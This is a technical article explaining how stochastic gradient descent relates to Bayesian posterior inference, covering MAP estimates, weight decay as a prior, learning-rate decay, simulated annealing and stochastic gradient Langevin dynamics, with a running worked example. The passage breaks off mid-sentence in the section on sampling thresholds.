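# Stochastic gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior: what optimisation captures of uncertainty

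## Posterior distributions, point estimates and stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the family of algorithms used to train most neural networks. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that lower the error on randomly chosen batches of data, and it ends with one setting of those parameters. Bayesian inference, a general theory of learning from data, instead produces a probability distribution over all possible settings, with more probability on those that fit both the data and prior knowledge. This distribution shows how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data, but computing it for a large network takes a great deal of computation. SGD takes much less, and because it is random, two runs on the same data rarely end with the same parameters. Researchers have therefore asked how far the randomness of SGD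 can substitute for Bayesian uncertainty.

### Bayes' rule and prediction by averaging

Write θ for the parameters and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) expresses what one believes about the parameters θ before seeing the data D. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed data under a model with those parameters. The posterior p(θ | D) is the product of the two divided by p(D), a constant that makes the total probability one.

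Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers a medical test that is correct 80% of the time for both infected and healthy people, in a population where 0.1% are infected. Infected people who test positive make up 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of the population, and healthy people who test positive make up about 0.2. The posterior probability of infection after a positive test is therefore only about 0.4%, four times the prior.

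With a neural network the hypotheses are parameter settings, and usually the aim is to predict an outcome y* for a new input x*. The Bayesian answer is the posterior predictive distribution,

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

which averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. Plugging in one best setting leaves out the doubt about θ, and the resulting predictions are generally too narrow. The difficulty is computational. As Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, point out, p(D) is itself an integral over every parameter of the network, and nobody can evaluate it for a large one.

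### The MAP estimate and weight decay

Optimisation avoids the integral. For N observations x₁, …, x_N, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, define the loss of a single observation as

ℓₙ(θ) = −log p(xₙ | θ) − (1/N) log p(θ),

so that each observation carries an equal share of the prior. Let L(θ) be the average of these N losses. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), and p(D), which does not depend on θ, plays no part in finding its peak. The setting that minimises L is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It is a point estimate, meaning a single parameter setting, and under a flat prior (one with constant density) it coincides with the maximum-likelihood estimate.

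Multiplying the average loss L by the number of observations N does not move its minimum, but it does change the width of exp(−N L), so the location of the minimum does not show how concentrated the posterior is. With a million observations, two settings whose average losses differ by one millionth differ in posterior density by a factor of e, about 2.7. With a hundred observations, the same difference in loss has a negligible effect on the density.

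Many practitioners who use weight decay are using a prior without calling it one. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². The negative logarithm of that prior is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting, shows that adding this penalty to the negative log-likelihood gives the negative log posterior, again up to a constant. In the average loss L the penalty becomes ‖θ‖²/(2Nσ²), and its gradient is θ/(Nσ²), so it shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction at every gradient step, hence the name weight decay. Conversely, a penalty c‖θ‖² added purely to prevent overfitting amounts to a prior proportional to exp(−c‖θ‖²), as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and stronger decay means a narrower prior.

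*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the reading of weight decay as a Gaussian prior to work by David MacKay in 1992, and notes that it fails for decoupled weight decay, which large networks now usually train with. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly, outside the gradient that adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale, so these optimisers no longer descend the penalised loss. With plain SGD, decoupled decay is equivalent to penalising the loss for suitable coefficients, so the reading still holds.

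### Parameter uncertainty and outcome noise

Parameter uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about θ that more data would reduce. Outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the outcomes that would remain even if θ were known exactly. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates outcome noise with someone who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler and gets slightly different readings, the hundredth as noisy as the first. The example of parameter uncertainty is a classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. It fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

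The distinction matters because a classifier with a single parameter setting θ already outputs probabilities, p(y* | x*, θ). For some picture, it may assign 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog". A second setting might fit the training data equally well but assign 20% to "cat" for the same picture, which cannot be inferred from the first setting's output.

An ensemble of trained networks can reveal uncertainty about the parameters. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for such ensembles, contrasts two cases. In the first, every network gives equal probability to all classes, which indicates a noisy outcome. In the second, each network gives nearly all the probability to one class, but the class differs between networks. The averaged probabilities are the same in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the second, which points to uncertainty about the parameters.

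There is less agreement about what a single network's probabilities do measure. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements about the outputs of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. According to most of them, these outputs do not measure epistemic uncertainty. According to one from 2020, they do capture outcome noise, while according to another from 2024, they reflect only the total of both kinds of uncertainty. These are opinions, not measurements, but the predictive integral supports the view most of them share, because an average over θ cannot in general be recovered from one value of θ. A network trained on ten images may well output probabilities near one half, but nothing guarantees that it will.

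The same variability can also count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features, so Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. For example, a model of house prices leaves more variation unexplained if floor area is not among its inputs.

### The SGD update and its noise

Computing the gradient of L exactly takes a pass over all N observations. SGD uses a minibatch of S observations, drawn at random, and takes the step

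θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ε ĝ(θ(t)),

where ĝ is the average of ∇ℓₙ over the minibatch and ε is the learning rate. On average ĝ equals the full gradient g = ∇L. The random difference between them is the gradient noise. If the S draws are independent, its covariance is C/S, with

C = (1/N) Σₙ ∇ℓₙ ∇ℓₙᵀ − g gᵀ.

C is the covariance of the gradient across observations. (Drawing without replacement multiplies C/S by (N−S)/(N−1), which is close to one for small minibatches and zero when the minibatch is the whole dataset.) Mandt and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the noise is Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and that C is roughly constant near a minimum.

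Whoever trains the model chooses ε and S, and neither appears in Bayes' rule. Any match between the spread of SGD's iterates and that of the posterior must therefore come from a particular choice of these settings or some relation between C and the shape of the loss.

The Hessian A, the matrix of second derivatives of L at the minimum θ̂, describes that shape. Close to the minimum,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂),

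and a large eigenvalue of A means that the loss rises steeply in the corresponding direction. The Fisher information F links A to C. It is the expected value of ∇log p(x | θ) ∇log p(x | θ)ᵀ when x comes from the model itself. Since the model's probabilities add up to one for every θ, differentiating that sum twice shows that F also equals the expected value of −∇² log p(x | θ). The first expression is a covariance of gradients and the second is a curvature. If the model describes the data correctly and N is large, C and A both approach F and so approach each other.

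Real networks seldom meet this condition. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) write the Hessian of a classifier as the average outer product of its gradients minus a residual term that vanishes when the model's probabilities match those of the data. Because training labels are fixed, an exact match would require probability one on every correct label, which a softmax classifier reaches only as its weights go to infinity.

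### How the posterior narrows with more data

Substituting the quadratic approximation into exp(−N L) gives a Gaussian centred at θ̂ with covariance A⁻¹/N. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, for a regular, correctly specified model, the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the Gaussian assign to any set of parameters goes to zero as N grows. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) states that the posterior resembles a Gaussian centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate with covariance F⁻¹/N, where F is the Fisher information. The prior loses its influence as N grows, and four times as much data halves the posterior's width.

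Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, lists the conditions meant by "regular": a single best parameter setting in the interior of the allowed range, finite and positive definite information matrices around it, a log-likelihood that is locally quadratic, and a prior density that is continuous at that setting. The classical theorem also keeps the number of parameters fixed as the data grow. Neural networks violate the first condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but leaves the function the same.

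### A running example: the mean of 100 observations

One problem is simple enough to compute everything by hand. Take N = 100 observations from a Gaussian with known variance 1 and unknown mean θ, and a flat prior. Let x̄ be the sample mean, and suppose that the sample variance (dividing by 100) happens to be exactly 1. Up to constants, the loss of one observation is ½(xₙ − θ)² and the average loss is ½(θ − x̄)². The quantities defined above then take the following values:

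- The MAP estimate is x̄.
- The Hessian A is 1, the Fisher information F is 1 and the gradient covariance C is 1.
- The posterior is Gaussian with mean x̄ and variance A⁻¹/N = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1.
- An SGD step is θ ← θ − ε(θ − m), where m is the mean of the minibatch. With S = 10 the gradient noise has variance 0.1.

The posterior is exactly Gaussian here, not just a large-sample approximation. A flat prior over the whole line does not integrate to one, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) mentions for this model, but the posterior is still a proper distribution. The flat prior is also a limit of proper priors. For a Gaussian prior of variance τ², Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive in *The Bayesian Way* a posterior variance of 1/(1/τ² + N), which tends to 1/N as τ² grows. With τ² = 1 and a prior mean of zero, the posterior changes only slightly,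 with a variance of 1/101 and a MAP estimate of 100x̄/101. Adding a weight decay penalty of θ²/200 to the average loss gives the same estimate.

For a new observation, the posterior predictive variance is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, while plugging in x̄ gives 1. Nearly all of this variance is outcome noise, so ignoring parameter uncertainty barely affects a prediction of the next observation. With four observations instead of a hundred, the predictive variance would be 1.25. For a question about θ itself, the posterior width of 0.1 describes all the uncertainty, even though it is small compared with the outcome noise.

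### Five distributions to keep apart

Discussions of SGD and uncertainty refer to at least five distributions over parameters. They differ in what varies and what stays fixed.

| Distribution | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | The parameters, weighted by prior and likelihood | Data, model, prior |
| Last iterate of annealed SGD | The minibatches drawn during the run | Data, starting point, schedule of falling learning rates |
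| Constant-rate iterates | The moment in one long run at which one reads off the parameters | Data, learning rate, minibatch size |
| Independent runs | The starting point and the minibatches | Data, training procedure |
| Estimates over fresh datasets | The data | The source of the data, the sample size, the estimator |

The posterior is the standard for judging the other four. It captures parameter uncertainty by definition, to the extent that the model and prior are sound. The remaining task is to compute it or sample from it.

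An annealed run, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, would capture the same uncertainty only if its last iterate were a random draw from the posterior. In the example, repeated runs from the same start would have to end at points scattered around x̄ with a standard deviation of 0.1. However, the learning rate is usually lowered so that the run converges to the minimum.

Mandt and colleagues describe SGD with a constant learning rate as first moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it. For these later iterates to represent the posterior locally, their covariance would have to equal A⁻¹/N in every direction, not just match its overall size. If the loss has several minima, the run would also have to visit each minimum's basin (the region from which descent leads to that minimum) in proportion to the basin's posterior probability.

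Independent runs reach different basins more easily, since each has its own starting point. Valdenegro-Toro notes that training the same network repeatedly on the same dataset gives similar but not identical results. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) derive equations for how the mean and covariance of the parameters across such runs change during training. The runs would match the posterior only if the share ending in each basin equalled that basin's posterior probability and the end points within each basin had the right spread. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of independently trained networks, are a strong practical baseline, but Sommer and Rügamer regard them as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

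Computing the estimate on fresh datasets measures its frequentist uncertainty, which is how much it would change if someone collected the data again. In the running example, with a true variance of 1, sample means of new sets of 100 observations have variance 0.01. The posterior variance is also 0.01, although the posterior is centred on x̄ and the sample means scatter around the true mean. In general, the two widths agree only if the model is right. Bochkina gives the large-sample covariance of the estimates as the "sandwich" A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, with A and C taken over the true distribution of the data, and it reduces to A⁻¹/N when C = A. If the observations have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, the posterior variance stays at 0.01 while the variance of the sample means rises to 0.04. The interval x̄ ± 0.196, nominally 95%, then contains the true mean in only about 67% of datasets.

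## Why a decaying learning rate ends in a single point

The theory of decaying learning rates began with *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which gives a method for finding the treatment level at which the average response reaches a target when each response is noisy. The experimenter tries a level, observes the response, and moves the level in proportion to the gap between response and target, with a step size that shrinks from trial to trial. SGD is the case where the response is a minibatch gradient and the target is zero.

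The step sizes ε₁, ε₂, … have to satisfy two conditions, now known as the Robbins–Monro conditions:

Σ εₜ = ∞ and Σ εₜ² < ∞.

The schedule εₜ = 1/t meets both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, explain intuitively that the infinite sum lets the parameters reach the region of high posterior probability from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes them converge to the mode instead of bouncing around it. They also use the same conditions for a sampler, which keeps moving across the posterior because it adds Gaussian noise at every step. Plain SGD has only its gradient noise, which fades too quickly to keep the parameters moving in this way.

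### Noise of order ε², pull of order ε

Take a quadratic loss in one dimension, with curvature A. Let vₜ be the mean squared distance between θ(t) and the minimum θ̂, averaged over the random choice of minibatches. An SGD step multiplies the distance by 1 − εₜA and adds noise with variance εₜ²C/S, so

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − εₜA)² vₜ + εₜ² C/S.

The argument for a vanishing spread has three premises:

1. The gradient noise has bounded variance, and the update multiplies it by the learning rate. Each step therefore adds ε²C/S to v.
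2. The loss curves upwards at the minimum, so each step also removes about 2εAv.
3. The learning rates tend to zero, but their sum is infinite.

Gradient noise and the pull towards the minimum balance when the variance of the iterates, v, is about εC/(2AS). This value is proportional to the learning rate ε, so it falls to zero as ε does. Because the learning rates sum to infinity, the iterates can move far enough in total for v to fall with it. In the running example with minibatches of 10, the balancing variance is 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0005 at a rate of 0.01, while the posterior variance is 0.01 in both cases.

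Robbins and Monro proved convergence without assuming a quadratic. They assumed a single root, bounded observations and, in the version closest to SGD, an average response that never decreases with the level. In outline, their proof adds up the changes in v over the whole run. The noise contributes a finite total, because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Since v cannot become negative, the pull must have a finite total too, so v converges to some limit. That limit must be zero, because otherwise the pull would persist and the infinite sum of step sizes would make its total infinite.

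### What happens when a premise fails

Langevin dynamics deliberately breaks the first premise by adding Gaussian noise with variance of order ε at every step, so that the iterates sample the posterior. SAGA, a variant of SGD, instead removes noise by storing an old gradient for every observation and using the stored values to cancel most of the minibatch noise. *On the SAGA algorithm with decreasing step* (2024) studies a family of algorithms running from SGD to SAGA. After rescaling to offset the shrinking steps, the limiting variance is positive for SGD and falls to zero for SAGA. The data, loss and posterior are the same for both, so the spread that SGD still has late in a run comes from its gradient noise.

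The second premise fails in directions where the loss is flat, which are common in neural networks and need a different analysis.

Suppose next that the learning rates shrink so fast that their sum is finite. In the running example, with one observation per step and a rate of 1/(2t²), about 36% of the starting distance remains on average however long the run continues. Repeated runs do end at different points, with a variance of about 0.14, but about nine tenths of that variance comes from the first step. The variance is fourteen times too large, and the distribution of end points is centred in the wrong place.

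The learning rate has to vanish, but its squares don't need to have the finite sum that Robbins and Monro required. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, prove convergence for rates proportional to 1/tᵖ, with any p greater than 0 and at most 1, provided that the gradient noise is bounded. This includes the schedule 1/√t, whose squares add up to infinity.

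Their theorem also covers losses with many minima. With probability one, SGD converges to a connected set of critical points (points with zero gradient) on which the loss is constant, though the set may vary from run to run. If the noise also pushes in every direction, the run does not converge to a set of strict saddles, which are critical points from which the loss falls in at least one direction. If the minima are isolated, each run therefore ends in one of them. If they form a continuous curve or surface, the theorem guarantees convergence only to the set as a whole. Different runs can end in different basins, but a single run gives no spread of values around its own minimum.

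In practice every run stops after finitely many steps, usually with a small positive learning rate, so some spread remains. *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) proves that after enough steps at a small constant rate ε, the last iterate typically lies within a distance of order √ε of the minimum, as the balance above suggests. Part of the starting distance also remains, roughly a fraction exp(−A Σεₜ) in a direction of curvature A. If the learning rates of a run add up to 10, almost nothing is left in a direction with A = 1, while about 90% is left where A = 0.01. Such runs from different starting points would scatter widely in the second direction, mostly because training is unfinished.

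Letting the rate fall still has a practical benefit. Mertikopoulos and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, at a constant rate, then started a "cooldown" with rates proportional to 1/t from several checkpoints. The cooldown lowered the training loss every time.

### The limit theorem for rates a/t

For the schedule εₜ = a/t, with a constant a and one observation per step, the recursion also gives the speed at which the spread vanishes. Suppose that v behaves like k/t for large t. From one step to the next it then changes by about −k/t². The pull contributes −2aAk/t² and the noise a²C/t², so k(2aA − 1) = a²C and

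v ≈ a²C / ((2aA − 1) t), provided that 2aA > 1.

With minibatches of size S, C/S replaces C. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*, attribute the full theorem to the probabilist Kai Lai Chung and prove it under weaker assumptions. The theorem also shows that √t (θ(t) − θ̂) becomes Gaussian.

The formula depends on the number of steps t, but the number of observations N enters only through A and C, which are averages over the data. More steps on the same data therefore shrink the variance it gives but don't change the posterior variance A⁻¹/N, which doesn't depend on t.

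The best constant is a = 1/A, which gives a variance of C/(A²t). Doubling it raises the variance by a third. Halving it gives 2aA = 1, where the variance falls more slowly, as (log t)/t, and for even smaller constants the variance falls as t to the power −2aA. Hodges and Lehmann therefore considered it natural to prefer a constant that might be too large to one that might be too small. In the running example, where A = 1, a run with a = 0.1 still has about 47% of its starting distance left after 1,000 steps and 24% after a million.

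With many parameters, the same condition applies in every direction. *Asymptotic Analysis of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the multi-dimensional theorem for rates a/tᵝ with β above 1/2 and up to 1. At β = 1, the fastest decay, every eigenvalue of the Hessian must exceed 1/(2a). Toulis and Airoldi (2014) point out in *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients* that this conflicts with stability, which requires a to be less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is typically orders of magnitude larger than the smallest, so often no value of a satisfies both conditions.

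### The running example with rate 1/t

In the example of 100 observations with sample mean x̄, sample variance 1 and a flat prior, let SGD use one observation per step and the rate 1/t. The update is

θ(t) = (1 − 1/t) θ(t−1) + (1/t) x,

where x is the observation used at step t. At t = 1 the starting value drops out, and from then on θ(t) is the plain average of all the observations used so far.

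If the run goes through the shuffled data once, θ(100) is exactly x̄ whatever the shuffle, so its variance given the data is zero. The same holds after any whole number of passes.

If each step instead draws an observation at random with replacement, θ(t) is the mean of t independent draws from the dataset. Its variance given the data is 1/t, which matches the limit theorem for a = A = C = 1. This variance equals the posterior variance, 0.01, after 100 steps, then falls to 0.001 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after 10,000.

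The variance across runs equals the posterior variance of 0.01 at step 100, so someone who stopped all runs there could wrongly conclude that annealed SGD samples the posterior. At that step, each run's estimate is the mean of 100 draws with replacement from 100 observations. This is a bootstrap replicate, and the bootstrap is a standard way to approximate how an estimate would vary over fresh datasets. In this model that variation has the same width as the posterior. But nothing in the schedule singles out step 100, and the matching step changes with the settings, so one would have to know the posterior width already to choose the right stopping time. With the rate 2/t, the variance reaches 0.01 after about 134 steps. With minibatches of 10 and the rate 1/t, it does so after 10. If the sample variance were 4 while the model still assumed 1, the posterior variance would stay at 0.01 and the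 runs would match it only at step 400.

### One pass over fresh data

The match looks less accidental when SGD uses each observation in a data stream only once, as it arrives. Toulis and Airoldi distinguish this setting from resampling a fixed dataset. SGD converges to the true parameter on a stream, but on a fixed dataset it converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, or to the MAP estimate if there is a penalty. On a stream, the number of steps t equals the number of observations N, so the limit theorem gives a variance of order 1/N.

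In the running example, the stream ends at x̄ after 100 observations. If the true variance is 1, the spread of end points across fresh datasets of size N equals the posterior's width for any N.

With several parameters, the variance of plain SGD generally no longer matches that of the posterior. For a correctly specified model and a learning rate of a/t, the formula of Toulis and Airoldi gives SGD a variance of a²λ/((2aλ − 1)N) in a direction where the Fisher information has eigenvalue λ. The large-sample posterior variance in that direction is 1/(λN). SGD's variance equals this only if a = 1/λ, and is otherwise larger. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 4, then a = 1 gives the posterior variance in the first direction and about 2.3 times the posterior variance in the second. Rescaling the gradient by the inverse Fisher information or averaging the iterates at suitably larger learning rates removes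 the excess.

Even with perfect agreement, the spread describes variation across many imagined datasets. A researcher with one stream of data and one run has a single number, x̄, and cannot tell from it alone whether its standard error is 0.1 or 10. The width has to come from a separate calculation. *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2016) develops two such calculations for averaged SGD. One estimates A and C and inserts them into the sandwich formula A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, and the other compares the means of successive batches of iterates.

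### Simulated annealing

Lowering the learning rate is often called annealing, which is easily confused with simulated annealing. That algorithm is designed to find the global minimum of a function U by sampling from the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), while lowering the temperature T. With U = N L, the Gibbs distribution at T = 1 is the posterior. Simulated annealing keeps lowering T to 0, where all the probability lies on the global minima. Stuart and Donald Geman used it in 1984 to search for the MAP image when restoring damaged images.

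Under suitable conditions, SGD with step sizes proportional to 1/t converges to the local minima, but in general not to the global ones. In *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, Gelfand and Mitter add artificial Gaussian noise with variance proportional to 1/(t log log t) at each step. Gradient noise of fixed variance adds a variance of only about 1/t² per step, so the artificial noise soon dominates. With enough of it, the iterates converge in probability to the global minima.

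The guarantee requires very slow cooling. The temperature in this scheme is proportional to 1/log log t, so it falls by only about a fifth between the millionth and the trillionth step. No practical schedule for a neural network resembles this, so the guarantee gives no reason to expect annealed SGD to find the global minimum.

Even a perfect annealer would return a single point rather than the posterior. In the running example, that point is x̄. With two minima, it may lie in the basin that holds less of the posterior probability. Suppose the posterior density is e times higher at the first minimum than at the second, but the curvature there is 100 times larger, so the first peak is ten times narrower. In one dimension, the first basin then holds only about 21% of the posterior probability, yet the annealer ends there every time. If several global minima tie, the limiting distribution is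 shared among them but still has no width around any of them.

### Cooling in language-model training

Many language models train on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, model the final phase as cooling. They describe the loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor:

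L(x, y) = c(y) + ½ k(y) x²,

where x is the position across the valley, y the position along the floor, and k the steepness of the walls. At a constant learning rate ε, x soon settles into a Gaussian with variance of about εσ²/(2k), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. This is the balance of noise and pull again. The average extra loss from bouncing between the walls is then εσ²/4, whatever the steepness, and the authors accordingly treat the learning rate as a temperature.

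They also find that the variance shrinks most at each step if the learning rate drops suddenly to about half the constant rate and then decays, approaching 1/(kt), the best choice in the limit theorem. Under this schedule 1/v grows by the same amount at every step, so the spread across the valley shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions, the predicted schedule gave the lowest final loss.

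Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps on web text. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 until the last 1,000 steps, then lowered it to a final value ε, which they varied. For the larger values of ε, the validation loss followed the line 3.145 + 110ε, so lowering the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 reduced the loss by about 0.055. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose at smaller ones. They attribute this rise to the rate falling too fast for the spread to keep up.

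A second experiment compared constant phases at three learning rates, each followed by a transition to the same final rate. The losses roughly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates, which fits the idea that this sum determines progress along the floor.

Both results agree with the cooling account, although they come from one small model early in its training. The theory behind them assumes a straight valley and omits momentum and weight decay, and the experiments measured only the loss. The learning rate acts as a temperature here in that a lower rate means less spread, but Liu and colleagues did not calibrate it so that T = 1 would correspond to the posterior, nor did they compare the spread of the weights with the posterior's.

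In *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, Liu and Hu (2025) use the same valley to study how high the constant rate should be. The Mpemba effect is the observation that a hot system sometimes cools faster than a lukewarm one. They derive conditions under which a higher constant rate would likewise speed up convergence during the decay. For some loss shapes, they find a rate at which the slowest part of the relaxation disappears. The work is purely theoretical, and they note that few studies have tested such schedules on full language models.

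## Langevin dynamics: adding noise so that the iterates sample the posterior

As the step size ε shrinks, annealed SGD loses its spread because the variance of its noise, of order ε² per step, shrinks faster than its pull, of order ε. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise whose variance is of the same order as the pull, so the two balance at a spread that hardly depends on the step size. If the noise and the pull are in the right proportion, that spread matches the posterior's. The method is named after the physicist Paul Langevin, whose 1908 equation describes a particle moving through a fluid while molecules strike it at random.

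### The update

With step size h, Langevin dynamics takes the step

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (h/2) ∇log p(θ(t) | D) + η(t),

where η(t) is fresh Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance h in every direction. The gradient of the log posterior is −N∇L, so without the noise this is gradient descent on the average loss with learning rate ε = hN/2. As in the search for the MAP estimate, p(D) plays no part.

In the running example of 100 observations, the gradient of the log posterior is −100(θ − x̄). Each step moves θ by a drift of h/2 times this gradient, which multiplies its distance from x̄ by 1 − 50h, and adds noise of variance h. If the iterates have variance v, the drift reduces it by about 100hv per step and the noise increases it by h. These changes balance at v = 0.01, the posterior variance. The exact stationary variance is 0.01/(1 − 25h), which approaches 0.01 as h goes to zero. Without the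 factor ½ in the drift, it would approach 0.005 instead.

### Why the posterior is stationary

Balancing the variances is enough to show that the iterates sample the posterior when it is Gaussian. For other shapes we need the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probability density p(θ, t) of a randomly moving parameter changes over time. We consider one parameter, with time advancing by h at each step. If U is the negative log posterior, the drift is f = −½U′.

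Over one short step the parameter moves by fh on average, with variance h. The expected value of any smooth function φ(θ) therefore changes by h times the expected value of fφ′ + ½φ″, up to terms of order h². Writing these expected values as integrals over p and integrating by parts moves the derivatives from φ to p. Since φ is arbitrary, this gives

∂p/∂t = −∂(fp)/∂θ + ½ ∂²p/∂θ².

The first term carries probability along with the drift, and the second spreads it out. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the same equation from the moments of a single step and point out that it is exact for Gaussian noise in the limit of small steps. Substituting the drift turns it into

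∂p/∂t = ½ ∂/∂θ [U′p + ∂p/∂θ].

If p is the posterior, proportional to exp(−U), then ∂p/∂θ = −U′p and the bracket is zero at every θ. The density therefore does not change, so the posterior is a stationary distribution. Up to a constant factor, the bracket is the net flow of probability past the point θ. It is zero because equal amounts cross in both directions, a condition physicists call detailed balance. The same argument holds for many parameters, with gradients replacing the derivatives.

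Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, prove that the stationary distribution is unique if the noise acts in every direction, as it does here. They also show that Langevin dynamics is the simplest member of a large family. Two matrices define each member, one for the strength of the noise and one for a circulating motion. Under mild conditions, the family includes every continuous random process that has the posterior as its stationary distribution. For instance, multiplying both the drift and the noise covariance by the same fixed positive definite matrix leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, because the matrix multiplies the whole bracket, which is still zero (*Laplacian Smoothing Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, 2019).

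The process can take a long time to reach the posterior, even though the posterior is its stationary distribution. If two basins of the loss are separated by a ridge where the posterior density is a million times lower than at the bottoms of the basins, the process rarely visits the ridge, so it rarely changes basin. The posterior must also be a proper distribution for the process to sample it. Where the loss and the prior are both completely flat, nothing pulls the parameters back, and the noise carries them further and further away.

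### Temperature

If the noise has variance Th instead of h, the second term of the Fokker–Planck equation is multiplied by T, and the stationary distribution becomes proportional to exp(−U/T). This is the Gibbs distribution from simulated annealing, with T as the temperature. The iterates sample the posterior when T = 1, and the method is plain gradient descent when T = 0. In the running example, the stationary variance is 0.01T. Distributions with T below 1 are called cold posteriors.

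Helias and colleagues show which statistical assumptions a given temperature implies. They train a network on half the summed squared error, with weight decay and noise. The stationary distribution of the weights is the posterior of a model whose outcome noise has half the variance of the training noise (per unit of time). The prior variance of each weight is that same half divided by the weight decay coefficient. Doubling the variance of the training noise without changing the weight decay therefore doubles both the assumed outcome noise variance and the prior variance. Raising the temperature of the likelihood without widening the prior requires increasing the weight decay in the same proportion as the noise variance.

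### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Every Langevin step needs the gradient over all N observations. Welling and Teh replaced it with a minibatch estimate, which gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (hₜ/2) [∇log p(θ(t)) + (N/S) Σ ∇log p(xᵢ | θ(t))] + η(t),

where the sum runs over the S observations in the minibatch and η(t) has variance hₜ. The factor N/S makes the estimate correct on average. The step sizes hₜ fall towards zero under the Robbins–Monro conditions, typically as a(b + t)^−γ with γ above ½ and at most 1.

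SGLD has two sources of noise. The injected noise has variance h. The gradient estimate has variance V, and the update multiplies the estimate by h/2, so it contributes variance h²V/4. The ratio of the gradient variance to the injected variance is hV/4, so the injected noise dominates as h shrinks.

In the notation used here, V is N²C/S. For the running example with single-observation batches, V = 100² × 1 = 10,000, so the gradient noise adds a variance of 2,500h² per step. This equals the variance of the injected noise when h = 0.0004.

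| Step size h | Equivalent SGD rate ε | Injected variance per step | Gradient-noise variance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |

Welling and Teh use this comparison to argue informally for convergence. They divide a long run into blocks of steps whose step sizes sum to h₀, so the injected noise in each block has total variance h₀. The gradient noise adds variance equal to V/4 times the sum of the squared step sizes in the block, which tends to zero in later blocks because the steps are smaller. Late in the run, each block therefore acts like one Langevin step with the exact gradient.

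Shrinking the step size h also removes a second error. A Langevin step of finite size only approximates the continuous process. The standard remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed move with a probability chosen to make the sampler exact, but the test requires a pass over all the data. Welling and Teh leave it out because the rejection rate goes to zero as h does.

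### From optimising to sampling

Early in a run, when h is large, the gradient noise dominates and SGLD behaves much like SGD. Later the injected noise dominates and the iterates begin to sample the posterior, with no change to the update rule. In the running example, the variance settles at 0.01 instead of shrinking to zero. Welling and Teh see this as a safeguard against overfitting, because the data don't justify locating the minimum more precisely than the posterior width.

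To decide when to start collecting samples, they define a sampling threshold. Without rescaling of the parameters, the condition is

hN²λ/(4S) = α, with α much smaller than 1,

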